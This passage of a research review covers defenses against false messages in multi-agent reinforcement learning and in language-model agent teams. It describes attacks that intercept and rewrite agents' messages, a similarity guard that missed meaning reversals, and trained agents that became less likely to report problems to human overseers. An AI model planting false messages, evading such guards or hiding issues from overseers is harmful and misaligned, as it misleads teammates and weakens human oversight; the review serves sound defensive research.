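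Song and colleagues left out only one or two messages from each set. In teams of five or more, sets that large fail AME's majority condition even if only one message is false. Their results therefore show how much performance drops when messages are left out, but they do not test the certificate.

### How AME performed under attack

Where messages overlap, AME did much better than its loose return bounds suggest. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 2 in the food and inventory tasks. With one or two false messages, the victim's reward was close to its reward without an attack, even against learned attackers.

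AME also beat undefended agents and adversarial training when three messages were false, which is more than its guarantee covers. In the food task, only ten of the 28 message pairs are then benign, but 15 of the 18 contaminated pairs contain one honest message, which may be enough to keep the policy from suggesting the attacker's action. Sun and colleagues also note that the certificates assume a worst-case attacker, and that real attackers, and even their own learned attackers, may be weaker.

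In the image task, AME still classified digits well when six of the eight messages to each agent were random. No guarantee applied, because only one pair of messages was benign. AME probably did well because random messages rarely lead to the same wrong action.

### A certificate for small changes to every message

AME has no guarantee if an attacker alters every message, however slightly. CroMAC, the method of Yuan and colleagues, addresses this case with a bound on Q-values. For each action *a*, the agent computes a number Q_low(a) such that

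Q_low(a) ≤ Q(τ, m′, a) for every m′ within the permitted distance of the received messages.

If the attacker stays within the norm bound, the benign messages are among these possible m′. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_low, which is the best choice if the worst permitted change has occurred.

For example, suppose a car receives a message *m* that is normally 1 for "clear" and −1 for "blocked". Its Q-value is 5m − 4 for driving on and −0.5 for braking. After receiving a 1, it normally drives on, with a Q-value of 1. If the message may be off by 0.2, the lower bound for driving on is 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0, and the car still drives on. If it may be off by 0.5, the lower bound falls to −1.5, so the car brakes. To protect against a false "clear", the defender must allow an error of epsilon = 2, because the true message could be −1. The lower bound then falls to −9, and the car brakes whichever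 message it receives.

A Q-value certificate of this kind can therefore cover changes to all eight messages at once, but only if epsilon is small enough for messages to influence the action. AME can certify an action after two teammates' messages have changed from −1 to 1 if enough of the other messages support it.

CroMAC treats each message as a partial view of the state and combines the views into one internal representation using a product of experts, a statistical rule that in its usual form gives more weight to the more certain views. During training, Yuan and colleagues perturb a representation of the state and derive the guarantee there. They then train the combined message representation to approximate this state representation, so how well the guarantee carries over to real messages depends on how close the two are. The bound also applies to a network's estimates of return. If the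 network overestimates an action's value, the lower bound may be too high as well, and the team's actual return can fall below it.

### Symbolic messages and noise

Song and colleagues try to make the messages themselves resistant to noise. Their method, Herm, encodes an agent's observations and recent actions as a vector of 64 to 256 numbers, built from a dictionary of random vectors. Each attribute, such as "horizontal position", has its own vector, and so does each range of values. To describe an object, the sender combines each attribute with its value, using an operation called binding, and adds the resulting pairs. It then binds each description to the object's identity and adds the results together.

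Anyone with the dictionary can reverse the process. To find an enemy's position, they unbind the enemy's identity and then the attribute, and look up the value whose vector is most similar to the result. The receiving agents don't need this step, because a small network learns to use the vectors directly. Random errors tend to leave the right entry as the closest match, because long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and each fact is spread over the whole message.

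Song and colleagues compared Herm with CroMAC and with MAIC plus AME. The table gives success rates in per cent under a one-step gradient attack, which shifts the numbers in a message in the most harmful direction by a fraction of the messages' typical maximum value.

| Task | Method | No attack | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, five against one | CroMAC | 64.5 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
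| | MAIC with AME | 77.8 | 60.8 | 34.2 | 6.2 |
| | Herm | 79.0 | 68.5 | 35.5 | 25.1 |
| Hallway | CroMAC | 99.3 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| | MAIC with AME | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Herm | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 92.7 |

Herm was the most robust in both tasks, although its win rate in the StarCraft battle fell by more than two thirds. MAIC with AME did slightly better than Herm in some StarCraft tests under a five-step gradient attack. CroMAC's certificate applies only up to the epsilon that its designer chose, so its poor results do not refute the certificate. Herm has no certificate against attacks. Its proofs describe how accurately a reader can recover facts from random vectors when nobody has tampered with the message.

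These tests, and others with random noise, cover only added disturbances. Song and colleagues did not test replacing a message with another valid one, and nothing in Herm's design prevents such a replacement. An attacker who controls a sender can use the ordinary encoder to send "enemy to the east" instead of "enemy to the west". The message is valid but false, and good error correction only ensures that the receiver decodes it as sent. An outsider without the dictionary could replay a message recorded earlier, unless authentication prevents it.

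Because the messages are readable, a receiver could check their claims against its own observations or a teammate's earlier reports, but Song and colleagues did not test this. Herm's rule for combining messages may even help an attacker. When an agent gathers information about its surroundings, it gives more weight to messages that differ from its own observation, since these are more likely to contain something new. A message with a similarity of 0.1 gets more than twice the weight of one with a similarity of 0.9, and a false report of a distant scene would get the same extra weight as an honest one.

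## Altered messages between language-model agents

Many recent multi-agent systems consist of large language models that send one another ordinary text. Each model has a role, such as programmer or reviewer, and reads its teammates' messages before it acts. In text, the size of a change is clearly a poor guide to its effect. Changing "clear" to "blocked" in a traffic report reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it.

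Methods built on l_p norms do not transfer directly to text, because they assume fixed-length inputs of real numbers, whereas text is a variable-length sequence of discrete characters (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025, *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*). Researchers have therefore tried other measures of distance.

### Counting edits

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. Changing "The road is now clear" to "The road is not clear" reverses the meaning of the message, but the edit distance is only 1.

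| Altered message | Edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The raod is now clear" | 2 | Same |
| "The road is not clear" | 1 | Reversed |
| "There is no longer anything in the way" | At least 17 | Same |

Even a bound of one edit permits the reversal. The paraphrase is 17 characters longer than the original, so permitting it requires a bound of at least 17 edits. The original has only 21 characters, so that bound would also let an attacker rewrite most of it.

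Edit bounds work better for typing errors. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes them as useful when the attacker is willing to introduce misspellings. They also make proofs possible. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate how far a single edit can shift a text classifier's scores. If the correct class leads by 5 points and one edit can cut the lead by at most 2, no two edits can change the answer. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, they proved that the classifier stays correct after any single edit for 38.80 per cent of articles, and after any two edits for 13.93 per cent.

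*AdaptDel* (2025) defines such a certificate as a guarantee that the output stays the same for every text within a given number of edits of the original. This guarantee suits the classification of news by topic, because changing one letter seldom turns a sports report into a business report. But "now clear" and "not clear" also differ by one letter, and a car that responds to both in the same way is not robust.

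### Comparing embeddings

Another option is to compare embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes to represent texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Ideally, it is high when two texts have the same meaning and low otherwise.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a guard in a deployed system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. The two versions scored 0.9608, so the guard raised no alarm. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the audit. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the scores of the changed instructions (0.832 to 0.9997) overlapped with those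 of the faithful rewrites (0.869 to 0.993).

The similarity score depends heavily on shared words. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly all the words. In all 180 of Frias's comparisons between typical reversals and full restatements, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. In a similar example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about funding had a similarity of 0.96 to the same sentence with "very well" added and 0.98 to its negation. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), this happens because networks learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

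Embeddings contain some information about reversals. When a reversal and a paraphrase shared the same number of words with the original, the two best networks in the audit gave the paraphrase the higher score in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of pairs. But the best threshold varied with the number of shared words, so no single threshold worked well. The audit was also small, with ten original texts for each of two tasks. Even a perfect measure of this kind would require the original message, which the receiver does not have.

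### Intercepting one agent's messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets no limit on how much an attacker can change a message. The attacker can read and alter the messages sent to one victim agent, but cannot interfere with the other agents, their communication with one another or their tools. Every message the victim receives may be false, not only a minority of them. The attacker knows the team's task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected. A separate language model writes the false messages and adapts them as the conversation goes on.

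The attacker had one of two goals. The first was to make the whole system refuse its task. The second was to make it produce a particular output, which was a wrong answer label for multiple-choice questions and an unwanted extra function for programming problems. He and colleagues tested four ways of connecting the agents:

- In a **chain**, each agent passes its work to the next.
- In a **tree**, agents discuss the task in small groups and report to a parent.
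- In a **complete** structure, every agent can talk to every other.
- In a **random** structure, the connections change from task to task.

The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent for teams built with AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Task and goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, wrong label | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
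| Programming (HumanEval), extra function | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Biology questions, refusal | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval), refusal | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

The structure mattered most when other agents could see that something was wrong. They can object to a wrong label during discussion because it contradicts the answer they would work out themselves. They have less reason to remove the extra function because the program still works. In the complete structure, moving the victim from second to last of three speakers raised the success rate for wrong labels from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent, presumably because no agent spoke afterwards to correct the error.

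He and colleagues also attacked two systems that mimic software companies. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attack succeeded in 75.7 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when the victim was the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4 to 69.3 per cent of cases when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, both of whom take part directly in writing the code. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its rules, which fix the goal and output of each phase.

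The wrong-label results provide little evidence about plausible lies. The attacker aimed for a label four letters after the correct one, such as E when the correct answer was A. The questions offer only the answers A to D, so a simple check for a permitted answer would have stopped every successful attack of this type.

### One false message on one link

Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, studied less conspicuous alterations. They replaced the messages on one link from one agent to another with false content that was relevant to the task, and let the other agents continue as usual. They repeated the test for every other link. They measured the share of tasks that a team completed correctly without interference but got wrong under attack.

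In the main scenario, five or six agents handle refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. One agent can look up the customer's records, another has the company's policy, and a supervisor relies on their reports. A false message from the first agent could turn a correct refusal into an approval.

Averaged over links, tasks and models, about 35 per cent of these attacks succeeded when the agents formed a chain and about 10 per cent when every agent could talk to every other. The number of messages each agent receives may explain the difference. Each agent after the first in a chain receives only one message, so an attack on that message leaves the agent with no unaltered ones, whereas an agent in a fully connected team of five would still have three unaltered messages out of four.

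More connections help only if the agents have overlapping information. In a second scenario, agents with identical roles debated questions that all of them could read, and the attack's average success rate was only about 7 per cent. A debater can notice the error by solving the problem again, but the supervisor in the refund scenario cannot see the customer's records.

Attacks also succeeded far more often on some links than on others. In the refund scenario, the most damaging 20 per cent of links accounted for 59 per cent of successful attacks. Li and colleagues tried to predict these links without attacking the team. They ranked the links using features of the communication network and the accuracy a team lost when a link was removed or its messages were replaced with uninformative filler. The top 10 per cent of links accounted for 33.9 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 15.5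 per cent for randomly chosen links.

A detector that compares the claims in a message with the receiver's other evidence prevented 32.2 per cent of attacks when placed on the top 20 per cent of links, nearly as many as when it monitored every link (34.0 per cent). Attackers can also predict a fixed choice of links. When they knew which links the detector covered and altered messages on three others, their success rate rose as high as 97 per cent.

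These experiments measure how much harm a false message does once it is on a link, but not how easily an attacker could put it there. Attacks on links between internal agents were often the most damaging, with a success rate of about 70 per cent in a ring of agents, but an attacker would have to break into the system to reach those links. Links from agents that talk to customers or read user-editable records are easier to reach, and attacks on them succeeded 5 to 18 per cent of the time.

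The attack success rates are also coarse. The refund scenario had only 20 test cases, and one model solved 40 per cent of them without interference when its agents formed a hierarchy. That left eight cases to attack, so each case changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The measure also ignores cases in which a false message leads a team from a wrong answer to the right one, as sometimes happened in the navigation task described earlier.

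### What carries over from reinforcement learning

In both settings, an agent acts on claims it often cannot check, and honest teammates can limit the damage from false ones. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that a saboteur reduced the performance of language-model teams very little in two tasks that involved ranking survival equipment. The paper suggests that group discussion diluted the saboteur's influence, as it did the influence of experts.

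Most language-model agents did not learn to communicate by training together for a shared reward. They use ordinary language, which the attacker also knows. Tu and colleagues found that a private learned code made attacks harder to transfer from one network to another, but ordinary text lacks this protection. The attacker in the study by He and colleagues did not need to know the victim's model or train against it. Text can also contain instructions, so a false message can persuade an agent to abandon its task, whereas a false demand report can only mislead a distributor about demand.

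People can read these messages, which *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) counts as a practical advantage over learned numeric messages. A human supervisor may notice a strange instruction, but can't tell that a plausible report is false just by reading it. Language-model agents can also develop messages that most people would struggle to decode, as they did in *GlossoGen* (2026) when they worked under time pressure and could discuss their performance after each round.

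Some systems pass a model's internal vectors between agents instead of text, so changes to a message can again be measured with a norm. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) linked severe failures to random replacement of these vectors or to changes with a large norm. Reversing the vectors' direction at a similar magnitude changed only 2 of 21 correct answers. A norm bound would therefore rule out some of the worst attacks, but size alone did not predict the damage. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that inspecting visible text cannot reveal attacks of this kind.

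The two fields also measure harm differently. Studies of language-model teams usually count failed tasks, or cases in which the attacker got the intended output, rather than measuring lost return. An attack success rate gives a wrongly approved refund of 5 dollars the same weight as one of 5,000, so researchers cannot convert it into lost reward without knowing how much reward each error loses.

### Language-model teams trained together

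The differences shrink when language models learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on one collective reward. A chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and they coordinate through a message board. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. These reviews might catch some false messages. But the agents also became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, so people might not hear about an attack that the agents had noticed.

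*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents directly for sharing and using information. Each agent sees part of a table that rates several options as −1, 0 or 1 on various attributes, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. Senders earn a reward for information only if it is true and they have evidence for it. Receivers earn a reward for including their teammates' reports in their calculations, and the scoring uses the value stated in each report.

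Suppose an agent knows that four of an option's five ratings add up to 2, and a teammate reports that the fifth is 1 when it is really −1. The true total is 1, but the agent earns part of its reward for calculating 3, and loses that part if it distrusts the report and answers 2. Training therefore teaches senders to be honest and receivers to trust them, so these agents may share the weakness of other teams trained only on honest messages.

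Limited evidence weakly suggests that training did not make these agents more gullible. They failed to use teammates' input in 22.8 per cent of conversations after training, down from 26.3 per cent before. On a separate test of answering correctly under peer influence, all three trained models improved by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The main experiments did not include an attacker who altered messages.

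*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists poisoned messages within a team as a threat and calls research on robustness to attacks underdeveloped. Two studies come close to testing this robustness. In one, *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), agents use multi-agent reinforcement learning to learn whom to communicate with. When an agent that deliberately gave wrong answers replaced one of three team members, accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points, compared with 8.57 to 10 points for three other methods. These figures are all consistent with a 70-question test, on which Agent Q-Mix would have lost two correct answers and the other methods six or seven.

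*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) paired trained agents with a small, untrained language model to solve math problems through debate. Agents trained to cope with unreliable partners answered more accurately than agents trained by an ordinary method. But the partner was merely weak, and the one in *Agent Q-Mix* gave wrong answers without learning which ones its teammates would believe. An attacker that adapts to a jointly trained team would be a harder test.
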